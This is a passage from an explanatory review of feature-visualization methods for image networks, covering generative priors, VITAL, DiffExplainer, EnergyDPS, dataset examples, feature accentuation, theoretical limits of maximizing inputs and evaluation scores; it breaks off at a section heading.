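Searches with this generator tended to end at nearly the same image wherever they started. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they almost always gave a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore replaced the search for a single best image with a process that keeps moving among good ones:

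x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The prior term, with weight ε₁, makes the image look more like photographs in general. The target term, with weight ε₂, raises the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to class c. The last term adds random noise of size ε₃ to encourage variety. For a hidden unit, the update raises the unit's activation instead of the classifier's confidence. Older methods are special cases of this update. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) gives the free search, and (λ, 1, 0) gives a search that penalizes large values.

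Nobody can write down p(x), the probability of a photograph, but a network trained to remove noise gives an estimate of its gradient. If R(x) is the cleaned-up version of x, the difference R(x) − x points towards more probable images. Pixels proved too hard to work with, so the final method applies the idea to codes:

y ← y + ε₁ · (R(y) − y) + ε₂ · ∂log p(c | G(y))/∂y + N(0, ε₃²)

In the version that gave the best images, R generates an image from the code, passes it through the classifier that the generator learned to invert, and extracts a new code. This version used the weights ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. The prior has more influence than its small weight, ε₁, suggests, because the generator still produces every image. Raising ε₁ made the images more generic and less like the chosen class.

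The cardoon images from this method varied about as much as random photographs of cardoons. They therefore represent the class better, but not necessarily the unit, because much of the variety comes from the prior and the classifier only has to classify the results as cardoons. The images for a hidden unit known as a face detector are more informative. They included human and dog faces, but also the windows of a house, which few people would have expected from the unit's label, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch.

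Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to an image-captioning network. The method failed to produce good images of people or giraffes, and they note that neither is a category in the generator's training set. An auditor therefore could not conclude from a poor image of a giraffe that the captioning network had learned little about giraffes. Some other images were unrecognizable but still scored highly for the requested caption, so even this prior did not exclude noise-like solutions.

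### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object that with a generative prior, nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Their own method has no generator, and it doesn't maximize the activation either. It looks for an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real reference images:

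1. Choose 50 references. For a class score, these are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, the program cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps those with the highest average activation, at most one per photograph.
2. Run the references through the network and record the activations of every channel at a few layers.
3. For each channel, sort each reference's values by size and average the sorted lists.
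4. Run the current image, which starts as noise, and sort its values in the same way.
5. Compare the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, and adjust the pixels to reduce the squared differences. Repeat from step 4.

Suppose a channel has four positions in the image, and the averaged reference list is 0, 0, 2, 6. The current image gives 7, 1, 5 and 3. The largest value, 7, should become 6; the next largest, 5, should become 2; and the other two should become 0. The average squared difference is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. An image that repeats a dog's eye all over scores badly, because the channel is strongly active in only a few places in real photographs. But the score doesn't depend on where those places are. Görgün and colleagues say that matching distributions loses local details and leads to unrealistic structure, as in their image of a Persian cat.

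Matching every activation would also copy the background. Many photographs that activate a unit for birds' beaks contain grass, so the channels for grass are active too. For hidden units, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit in that photograph. If a grass channel has an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0, the product is 0 and the search doesn't copy the grass. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among earlier parts of the network, so any mistake in that division affects the picture.

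The standard version for class scores doesn't use relevance scores. When Görgün and colleagues added them for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept the cap and the colour of the spore print but lost the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between making the image easier for people to interpret and staying faithful to the model's exact reasoning. If the relevance scores are right, the standard image includes a stem that matters little to the classifier.

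VITAL cannot show anything that its references lack. For the dog unit that also responds to fur rugs, VITAL could never produce the speckled pattern, and rugs would influence the image only if rug patches ranked in the top 50. Sorting a larger set of patches into groups can help. For one ResNet50 channel that responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, VITAL made a separate image from each group of references.

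Görgün and colleagues also tested the effect of adding photographs from other classes to the references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP, a separate network, recognized the intended class in 47% of the generated images, down from 67%. The network under study still assigned more than 99% of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the contamination.

### DiffExplainer: searching for a prompt

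A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for the prompt whose pictures activate a unit most:

t* = arg max E[ a(D(z, t)) ]

Here t is the prompt, z is the starting noise and D(z, t) is the picture. Some parts of the prompt are ordinary words that the researcher has fixed. The rest are blanks, which the program fills with adjustable numbers that need not correspond to any word. At each step, it:

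1. passes the prompt through a text encoder, which converts it into the form the diffusion model uses;
2. draws fresh noise and generates a picture;
3. runs the network under study on the picture;
4. traces the gradient back through the diffusion model and the text encoder, and adjusts the blanks.

Drawing new noise each time keeps the prompt from fitting one noise pattern, so the finished prompt can generate many pictures. Using a fast diffusion model, which needs fewer than ten denoising steps, keeps the amount of computation manageable. A researcher can narrow the question by fixing some of the prompt's words, for example by starting it with "A texture of".

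Pennisi and colleagues argue that the 2016 generator can hide what a network has learned, because it can produce only the kinds of images it was trained on. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the generator still produced bees, while their method, DiffExplainer, produced flowers with no bee. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and for "flagpole" it produced the American flag. Another version of DiffExplainer, which allows only real words, produced the prompt "a picture of flower cluster" for the "bee" class of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

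The flowers are worth investigating because a picture without a bee should not get a high "bee" score. But the two methods differ in their objectives as well as their priors. Nguyen and colleagues maximized the raw class score, while Pennisi and colleagues maximized the class probability, which also rises when the scores of competing classes fall. Flowers might get a high probability partly because they resemble few other classes. The pictures also don't show that bees matter less than flowers. Measuring the "bee" score on real photographs of flowers with and without bees would test both possibilities.

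Pennisi and colleagues also go too far when they suggest that working through text frees the search from the constraints of training data. The diffusion model was trained on captioned pictures, so it can generate only what it learned from them, and the search can find only images that some prompt can produce. The model may add a sunny meadow around the flowers whether or not the classifier uses the meadow. They do acknowledge that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images, depending on the random seed.

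Prompts are a bigger limitation for hidden units, since a unit may respond to a particular curve or texture that no phrase describes. Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. They tested a related method, *DEXTER* (2025), which searches for a prompt made of real words and gives it to an unmodified Stable Diffusion model. On one sparse autoencoder feature, its best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. The test covered only that feature and was run by researchers with a competing method, but DiffExplainer, whose blanks are not limited to real words, was among the methods that reached about 15.

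### EnergyDPS: guiding each denoising step

The competing method, EnergyDPS, does without a prompt and adds the gradient of the unit's activation while the diffusion model is removing noise. At each step i, the program:

1. uses the current noisy image xᵢ to predict the finished image x̂;
2. takes the diffusion model's ordinary step to a slightly cleaner image x′;
3. shifts that image in the direction that raises the activation of the predicted finished image:

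xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζβ · ∂a(x̂)/∂xᵢ

Here β sets the guidance strength and ζ is a step size. Zhou and colleagues designed the procedure to draw images with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(βa(x)), where p is the diffusion model's distribution. In practice, the procedure only approximates this target distribution.

Under this formula, the prior can hide patterns that strongly activate the unit and add details that don't affect it. Suppose β is 0.5, the speckled pattern has an activation of 40 and the spaniel with the red collar has one of 15. The guidance multiplies the odds in favour of the pattern by exp(0.5 × 25), or about 270,000. If the pattern is a billion times less likely than the spaniel under the diffusion model, the spaniel still appears almost every time. The collar appears about as often as it would in the model's unguided images of such dogs, because the unit's activation is the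 same with or without it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, writing that a natural-image prior may favour plausible images "while missing non-natural but model-relevant evidence".

The EnergyDPS experiments used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to explain sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, an image network. The autoencoder was also trained on ImageNet photographs. When an EnergyDPS image agrees with a feature's ImageNet examples, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the image and the examples both derive from the same collection.

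The images also depend on how the activation is defined. A feature has a separate activation at each position in a 16 × 16 grid, and Zhou and colleagues combine these into one score by adding 0.3 times the highest value to 0.7 times the average (counting negative values as zero). They found that this score suppressed repetitive textures better than the highest value alone. But an activation of 20 at a single position scores about 6, while an activation of 10 everywhere scores 10. This steers the search toward images that the feature covers, even if the feature usually responds to one small detail. The program also switches the guidance off whenever the score exceeds a preset cap, so the images don't show how strongly the feature can respond.

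In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second source of guidance that pulled the image towards a fixed text prompt. As they strengthened it, the match with the prompt rose from about 4 to 41 on CLIP's scale and the content of the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They conclude that explanations of a feature should not include outside goals, such as the class score that DiffExplainer adds in some of its experiments. The result also applies to their own prior, because if very different images activate a feature equally well, something other than the activation must determine which of them the search returns.

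### Choosing dataset examples

The alternative is to run the network on a collection of real images and show some of those that activate the unit. No optimizer or generator has added anything to these examples. They can also be varied enough to include surprises, like the spoon that activated a fur-texture unit in GoogLeNet. But someone has to choose the dataset, how many images to show, how to score and crop them, and which activation levels to sample, and each choice can change what the unit seems to detect.

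The natural dataset to search is the one the network was trained on, but Nguyen and colleagues note that a person examining someone else's network may not know which dataset that was. They add that even a suitable dataset will lack many informative images, because there are so many possible images. If the dataset contains no rugs, the examples cannot show that rugs activate the dog unit. Similarly, if an attacker has trained a network to misbehave when an image contains a certain sticker, examples can reveal the sticker only if it appears in the dataset.

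Researchers usually show a handful of the images with the highest activations. Zhou and colleagues showed four per feature, and *Plug & Play Generative Networks* showed nine for its cardoon unit. Those nine were much less varied than random photographs of cardoons. With so few images, a common kind of input can crowd out a rarer one. If a dataset has 500 dog photographs with activations around 10 and five rug photographs at 8, the top nine will all be dogs.

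Showing every image above a threshold has a different problem, which Zhou and colleagues describe mathematically. Very high activations are rare, so many images that pass a high threshold only just pass it. Raising the threshold slightly would remove them and might change what the unit seems to mean.

The whole range of activations can be sampled instead, either by taking a few images from each level or by drawing images at random with weights that depend on activation. Zhou and colleagues analyse weights proportional to exp(βa), where a is the image's activation. With one dog photograph, one rug and one bicycle, the chances of drawing each are:

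| β | Dog (activation 10) | Rug (activation 8) | Bicycle (activation 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | almost 0% |

At β = 0, the sample reflects only the dataset, not the unit. At high β, it contains only the top images. An intermediate β makes the rug visible, and printing the activation beside each photograph would show how the photographs rank. However, people then have to look at more images, some of which activate the unit only weakly and for reasons that are hard to identify.

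Cropping helps separate features that merely occur together, like the lawn mower and the grass. VITAL scores small patches, so it can compare a patch of mower with a patch of grass. An earlier method, which Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison, slides a blank square across the photograph and highlights the region where covering the image lowers the activation. This gives direct evidence about the unit, but it can miss features that appear twice, since covering one copy leaves the other visible. A tight crop can also mislead by removing context that the unit needs. If the unit responds to mowers only on grass, the cropped mower will wrongly look like a sufficient explanation.

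Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, question whether activation is the right score for choosing images. They observed that an image can activate a unit strongly even when the network makes little use of that unit in its answer. They therefore rank images by the unit's relevance to a chosen output, calculated with the same backward method that VITAL uses, and mask all but the parts of each image that matter to the unit. For one channel of VGG-16, an image classifier, the 12 most relevant image segments for the output "dog" showed fur.

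The same unit can have a different set of examples for each output, which helps show how the network uses it. But selecting examples by relevance can leave out inputs that activate the unit. If rugs activate the dog unit but later layers don't use that activation for any rug, Achtibat and colleagues' method would select no rugs. This omission is reasonable when explaining the classifier's current answers, but it is a drawback for anyone who plans to reuse the unit in another system, where later layers may use it differently.

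### Feature accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) combines real examples with optimization. It starts from a photograph x₀ and changes it to strengthen what the unit responds to:

x* = arg max E[ a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Here f(x) is the activations in one of the network's layers, usually an early one, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The penalty keeps the new image close to the photograph in that layer's activations rather than in pixels. At every step, the program applies the same 16 crops to both images, averages over them, and adjusts the strengths of the new image's Fourier components.

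The results depend on λ and on the layer used to measure distance from the photograph. With λ at zero, the image drifts far from the photograph, and with a very high λ it hardly changes. Measuring distance in pixels allows only faint patterns spread over the whole image, while using a very deep layer lets in objects that were never there. Early layers gave the most useful results, mostly exaggerating details already present. For example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the "truck" score suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for a truck's side. Smoothing the curtain in the original photograph and checking the score again would test that explanation.

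The method can also produce false evidence. When the researchers strengthened the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, such as "school bus", the image changed substantially, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier had detected something bus-like in the iguana. A viewer could also miss a feature that is present, because a photograph that already shows it perfectly would not change. The amount of change therefore does not indicate how much of the feature was in the original photograph.

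To deal with this, *Feature Accentuation* uses an attribution map, which estimates how much each region contributed to the activation, and shows the changes only where the map's values are high. These values are usually rescaled separately for each image, so even a trivial contribution can look strong. The paper instead rescales them across many images, so the whole iguana can be masked for "school bus". The final picture therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the search.

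The researchers state that their explanations come only from the network under study because they use no generator. This rules out a learned prior, but they chose the crops, the layer and λ partly because the results looked natural, and anything the search leaves unchanged comes from the photograph. They also acknowledge that revealing a false cue may require moving an image far from the original, which the penalty discourages. If a classifier relies on a watermark to recognize horses, strengthening "horse" in an unmarked photograph might require adding a watermark, which a high λ could prevent.

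## Mathematical results on what a maximizing input can reveal

Even if a search always found the input with the highest possible activation, it would not show how the unit responds to other inputs. For example, suppose two units each receive a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. The first outputs x and the second outputs x¹⁰. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a search for either extreme gives the same result for both units. But at x = 0.8, the first outputs 0.8 and the second only about 0.11.

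### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about this problem. In their setup, an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the activation f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization gives the user the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. The user then applies a rule, called a decoder, that uses this information to predict the activation for every possible input. The decoder can be anything, including a person's judgement, and its score is its largest error on any input.

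A decoder that always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max has an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. For example, if the extremes are 0.2 and 1, it predicts 0.6 for every input and is never wrong by more than 0.4.

The main theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every decoder, some unit with the same extremes makes the decoder's largest error at least half the range. The proof uses two functions with the same minimum, at x = 0, and the same maximum, at x = 1. One stays at the minimum until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to the maximum. The other rises linearly to the maximum at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, one is at the minimum and the other at the maximum, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The same two functions also prove a second theorem, that the user can't even be sure which extreme an activation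 is closer to.

Both functions only ever rise, and both consist of straight pieces, so knowing either fact in advance doesn't help the user. A large enough neural network can compute each of them exactly, so knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help either. Geirhos and colleagues even construct training data for which each function is the best possible solution, which rules out any help from knowing that the network learned by minimizing its error. They go through increasingly strong assumptions:

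| What the user knows about the unit | Can the extremes guarantee accurate predictions? | Can they guarantee which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, or it only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
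| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input, or a constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity hardly reduces the worst-case error. For convex functions, their proof shows only that this error is at least a quarter of the range, but it can be nearly half. On [0, 1], the functions x and x¹⁰⁰ are both convex and reach the same minimum and maximum at the same points, but near x = 0.955 they differ by about 0.945. Any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.47 for one of them.

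A limit on how fast the activation can change is more useful, as long as it is low. Suppose the activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If it can't change faster than 1.1 per unit of x, it must be between 0.45 and 0.55 at x = 0.5. If the limit is 2, the activation there could be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples suggest that activations in ordinary image networks can change far too fast for such a limit to be useful. Activations tend to change more slowly in adversarially trained networks, but the limit would help only if it were less than twice the slowest rate that could connect the two extremes.

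The result for weighted sums may seem surprising, because the search in the first section recovered the weights of such a neuron exactly. The difference is in how the search limits the input. Take a neuron with weights 3/7 and 4/7 and another with weights 6/7 and 1/7. If each pixel can be anything from 0 to 1, both neurons have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, they give 0.43 and 0.86. (Geirhos and colleagues' proof treats a function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable. It overlooks this case, which makes their negative result slightly stronger.)

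A regularizer can fix this, as they point out. If the search subtracts x₁² + x₂² from the activation, the best inputs for the two neurons are about (0.21, 0.29) and (0.43, 0.07), which have the same proportions as the weights. Here the regularizer makes the result more faithful, because without it the search ends up in the corner. But users can read off the weights only if they already know that the unit is a weighted sum.

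### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

The theorems prove that a misleading unit exists, but not that training would ever produce it, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they do not show how often training on real data produces such functions. Their result for trained networks also uses artificial data, so it does not cover networks trained on photographs.

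The theorems also use a decoder's largest error on any input, including static, so a decoder that was right about every photograph but wrong about one speckled pattern would fail. This is the right standard for an auditor worried about sabotage, but it is too strict for predicting behaviour on ordinary photographs.

Borowski and colleagues found that people predict activations from feature visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorems, because a person's expectations may happen to suit a particular unit. They argue that this success would be offset by worse-than-chance predictions on other units, and that the person couldn't tell in advance which kind of unit they were looking at. But if training almost never produces the other kind, those failures would be rare. The theorems therefore can't predict how well people will do, which only experiments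 on trained networks can show.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier for people to predict, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most, ran the usual search, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People had predicted a unit's activations better when its gradient turned less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). But a second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's scores. The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

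The theorems also assume that the user sees only the extremes. A single measurement at x = 0.8 would distinguish the functions x and x¹⁰. Adding more extremes helps less, because two units can share their top five or ten dataset examples and still behave differently on very similar images.

A random sample of inputs can give guarantees about how well a concept matches a neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses methods that choose, from a fixed list, the concept that best matches a neuron's activations. If the test images are a random sample and the list is finite, the paper can bound how much better a match looks on the sample than it really is. To illustrate the scale, a textbook bound for simple accuracy implies that with 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, there is at least a 95% chance that no concept's measured accuracy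 is more than about 2.2 percentage points too high. Such a guarantee covers only images from the same source as the sample, so it would not rule out a rare trigger such as an attacker's sticker. The correct concept might also be missing from the list.

Choosing the inputs freely also helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a result by Liu about functions that are sums of terms, each depending on only one direction in the input. Under some further conditions, an algorithm that chooses its own inputs and observes noisy outputs can recover all of these directions. An auditor with access to a network can also choose inputs, but a deep network's units may not have this form.

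How much a maximum misses depends on whether the lower activations matter to the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes measuring this by setting the neuron's activation to zero for each input, recording how much worse the network's predictions become, and calculating how much of the total damage comes from the inputs with the highest activations. If all inputs mattered equally, the top 1% would account for 1% of the damage. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives evidence that lower activations can matter. To suppress a concept, it masks only the range of a neuron's activations associated with that concept, which did less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. If different concepts occupy different ranges of the same neuron, an image that maximizes the neuron can show only the concept in the highest range.

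### A regularizer is a prior

The theorems concern an ideal search with no regularizer. To describe what a regularized search returns, Zhou and colleagues rewrite it in terms of probability. The search maximizes a(x) − λR(x). Since larger numbers have larger exponentials, the same image also maximizes

π(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)) · exp(a(x))

This can be read as a probability distribution over images. The first factor is a prior that makes images with a low penalty more probable, regardless of how they affect the unit. The second factor gives more weight to images that activate the unit. A regularized search therefore returns the most probable image under a distribution whose prior comes from the regularizer.

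In the eight-pixel example, the edge has a total variation of 1 and produces an activation of 1, while the stripes have a total variation of 7 and produce an activation of 5. With a penalty weight of 1, the prior makes the edge e⁶, or about 403, times as probable as the stripes. The activation factor is larger for the stripes, but only by e⁴, or about 55. Combining the two factors makes the edge about 7 times as probable as the stripes, even though the stripes activate the unit more strongly.

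Writing the regularizer as a prior also makes its assumptions easier to check, because a researcher can examine which images the prior alone makes probable. A total variation prior assigns the highest probability to a uniform image, so it describes photographs poorly.

### Staying close to natural data

Zhou and colleagues propose replacing both the handwritten prior and the search for a single best image. They start from the distribution of natural images, p, and look for the distribution q that differs from it as little as possible while reaching an average activation of at least m:

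minimize KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m

If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, the answer is p itself. Otherwise, the answer is the exponential reweighting that EnergyDPS approximates:

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βa(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the average of exp(βa(x)) over natural images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, take any other distribution q and split log(q/p) into log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p). The second part equals βa(x) − log Z(β), so averaging over q gives

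KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · E_q[a(x)] − log Z(β)

Choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. The last two terms are then the same for every q with that average, and a higher average only increases them. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q_β. So q_β has the smallest divergence. Raising β raises the average activation (unless every image has the same activation), so a computer can find the right β by trial and error.

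Unlike a single maximum, the complete reweighted distribution determines how the unit behaves. Dividing q_β(x) by p(x) gives exp(βa(x)) up to a constant, and the known average activation fixes the constant. In the opening example, suppose the data contain every brightness equally often and β is 3. Brightnesses near 0.8 would then appear 55% as often as those near 1 for the unit that outputs x, but only 7% as often for the unit that outputs x¹⁰. This difference would be obvious in a large sample but might not be in a handful of pictures.

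### Objections to thresholds

Zhou and colleagues show that keeping only the images above an activation threshold also minimizes divergence from p, under the stricter condition that every image must exceed the threshold. The resulting distribution keeps p's proportions among the images that pass, and its divergence from p is −log of the share that pass.

Suppose each image is a single number x, the data follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the activation is x itself. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(βx) moves its centre to β without changing its shape, so an average activation of 2 requires β = 2. The divergence is then β²/2 = 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To reach the same average with a threshold, we must keep only values above about 1.57. About 5.8% of the data pass, so the divergence is −log 0.058, or about 2.85 nats.

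| | Reweighting | Threshold at about 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2 | 2 |
| Divergence from the data | 2.0 nats | 2.85 nats |
| Samples with an activation below 1.57 | 33% | 0% |
| Samples with an activation above 3 | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the distribution that changes if the required average rises to 2.1 | 4% | 21% |

The threshold gives a narrower picture of the unit. About 18% of the samples that pass it are within 0.1 of it, compared with about 6% of the reweighted samples above 1.57. This is the boundary bias that Zhou and colleagues object to. Their other objection is instability, which the last row of the table shows. They also prove that the divergence between two thresholded distributions is infinite, even for nearly equal thresholds. The infinite value exaggerates the instability, because the formula gives infinity whenever the second distribution excludes anything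 the first includes.

They found the same pattern in a simulation with points in four clusters, where the activation depended on a point's direction from the centre. At the highest average activation they tested, the distance from the original data was 0.51 for reweighting and 0.62 for a threshold, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Zhou and colleagues prove that reweighting always does at least as well as a threshold with the same average activation. This follows almost directly from the definition, since reweighting gives the smallest divergence of all distributions with that average, including the thresholded one. The proof doesn't show that people learn more from the reweighted images. A third of the samples in the example are below 1.57, and a person may find it hard to see what these weak samples share with the strong ones.

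### Objections to a single maximizer

A distribution's most probable image can be very unlike its typical images, which is the objection to showing only that one. Suppose each image has 10,000 independent values, each with a standard normal distribution, and the unit's activation is a weighted sum of these values, with a weight vector w of Euclidean norm 1. With β = 3, reweighting shifts the centre of the distribution from 0 to 3w without otherwise changing it.

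The most probable image is 3w, which has length 3 and an activation of 3. A typical sample also has an activation of about 3, give or take 1, but its length is √10,009, or about 100, because thousands of small random values add up. Zhou and colleagues prove a general bound, which implies here that the chance of drawing a sample within 50 of the most probable image is less than e⁻¹⁴⁰⁶. A search that stops a little short of the maximum would therefore still return an image that the distribution almost never produces.

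Yet the most probable image is the better explanation of this unit. It shows only the weights, while only about 0.1% of a typical sample's squared length lies in the direction that affects the unit. Averaging several samples would gradually remove the rest, but after four samples the remaining noise would still have length 50, compared with 3 for the feature. It would take about 1,100 samples to reduce the noise to the feature's length. People do much better with real photographs, since they can recognize a dog in four pictures without averaging pixels. But they also have to work out which of the shared details matter, and a typical image includes many that don't.

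Real generative models show the same gap between probable and typical images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. These were often cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even when the training data contained nothing similar. The usual sampling methods do not produce such images. So a better prior does not by itself make the most probable image look natural.

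A search may also return different images from different starting points, and the one with the highest activation is not always the clearest. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the clearest face for the model's face region came from a run that did not reach the highest activation. The paper recommends looking at several runs and choosing a representative image by eye. This would give clearer figures, but an auditor should be wary of choosing this way because people who expect a face will tend to pick the run that looks most like one.

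Zhou and colleagues generated images for one sparse autoencoder feature at increasing activations, and their results show what a single maximum can miss. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and often no ball. At high activations, they always showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A maximum alone would suggest that the feature is about balls. But the diffusion model may have added some of the courts, and measuring the feature's activation on photographs of empty courts would help to settle whether it did.

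Their simulation comparing sampling methods is less convincing. For regularized optimization, they used a regularizer that rewards points for being higher up, regardless of where the four clusters lie, so the resulting points were unsurprisingly far from the data. The test shows that a bad prior gives bad results, but a regularizer designed to match the data might have done much better.

### The prompt bottleneck

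Zhou and colleagues prove that methods such as DiffExplainer pay a cost for searching only among the distributions that prompts can produce. If q is a distribution that a prompt can produce, and its average activation is at least m, then

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The distribution p describes the images that the diffusion model produces before the search. The divergence of the prompt's images from p is at least the sum of two other divergences, the one of the ideal images from p and the one between the prompt's images and the ideal images.

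Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, the amount of dog face and the amount of red collar, each with a standard normal distribution. The unit responds only to the face, but every prompt that adds some face adds the same amount of collar. To reach an average activation of 2, the ideal distribution raises the average face to 2 and leaves the average collar unchanged, so its KL divergence from the original distribution is 2²/2 = 2 nats. A prompt has to raise both averages to 2, which gives a divergence of (2² + 2²)/2 = 4 nats. The extra 2 nats equal the divergence between the prompt's distribution and the ideal one, and they come entirely from the collar.

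The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to language, so the same shortfall applies to any method that can produce only certain distributions. The proof also doesn't show how large the shortfall is for a real feature. It would be zero if some prompt produced exactly the right images. Zhou and colleagues expect it to be small for class scores, because classes usually have names.

### Whether closeness to natural data is interpretability

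Zhou and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a small divergence from natural images. They chose natural images as the reference because people can recognize what these images contain by looking at them, and because the network they studied was trained on such images.

The examples above show why this use of the word is questionable. A typical sample in 10,000 dimensions is natural, but almost all of it is irrelevant to the unit. Any single image, whether a clear photograph of a dog or static, has an infinite divergence from a continuous distribution of natural images when treated as a distribution of its own. The measure therefore describes large collections of images, but people usually look at only a few. "Naturalness" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

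Zhou and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that interpretability differs from visual realism, and that natural images are a suitable reference only when people can understand the raw data. In seismic imaging, for example, they suggest comparing explanations with maps of how fast waves travel underground rather than with the recorded waves. Even for photographs, they acknowledge a gap between natural images and the concepts people understand, and they describe their method as an approximation.

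Their results also depend on which model they use as the prior for natural images. When they replaced the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, the average score on one image-quality measure fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that people should interpret the explanations relative to the chosen prior. The quality score rates only how the images look, so it doesn't measure how much the face model changed what the images suggest about each feature.

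## Measurements on the images and inside the network

Researchers compare visualization methods using several scores, including image quality, that a program can calculate without human viewers. Most of these scores measure either how strongly an image activates the unit or how much it resembles a photograph. The table shows which sense of "faithful" each score tests.

| Score | What it measures | Sense of faithful |
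|---|---|---|
| Activation strength | The unit's output for the image | Drive |
| The target network's own label | Whether the intended class gets the highest score | Drive, relative to other classes |
| Distance to real images | How far the visualizations are from photographs, according to some network's internal values | None, or part of processing if that network is the target |
| Recognition by other networks | Whether they give the image the intended label | None for the target network |
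| No-reference image quality | How good the image looks, according to a trained model | None |
| Similarity of internal activations | Whether the image activates the same units at each layer as photographs do | Processing |

None of these scores tests prediction or origin. Testing prediction usually requires experiments with people, and testing origin requires a comparison like the one with the network trained on cut-up photographs.

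### Activation and the network's own label

Activation strength directly measures how strongly an image drives a unit, but it is weak evidence of whether the image is readable. Borowski and colleagues stopped the search once an image activated the unit about as strongly as natural images do. The resulting images looked no more natural than ordinary visualizations, had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. So excessive activation alone does not explain why optimized images look unnatural.

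Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly visualizations and photographs activated 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50. For each neuron, they used the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. Their score is the chance that a random visualization activates the neuron more than a random one of those photographs. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26.

The low scores are odd, because the Fourier method and MACO maximize activation and VITAL does not. Geirhos and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, observed that optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than natural images do. The two groups used different neurons and search settings, so the scores may depend as much on how well each search was tuned as on the methods themselves.

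For an output unit, a program can also check whether the network gives the image the intended label. This is a weak test, since the noisy "bell pepper" image from the first section passes it. An image can also fail the test while activating its unit strongly. Suppose a search raises the "Maltese dog" score from 0 to 20, but the "silky terrier" score also rises, to 25. The network then labels the image a silky terrier, even though the search raised the "Maltese dog" score as intended.

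When Görgün and colleagues used MACO to visualize "Maltese dog", ResNet50 gave the image a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. They conclude that MACO adds irrelevant features that mislead the network. But the features that raise the coral reef score might also raise the Maltese dog score, which would make them relevant to the unit. Removing the reef-like parts and measuring the Maltese dog score again would show whether they do.

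### Distance to real images

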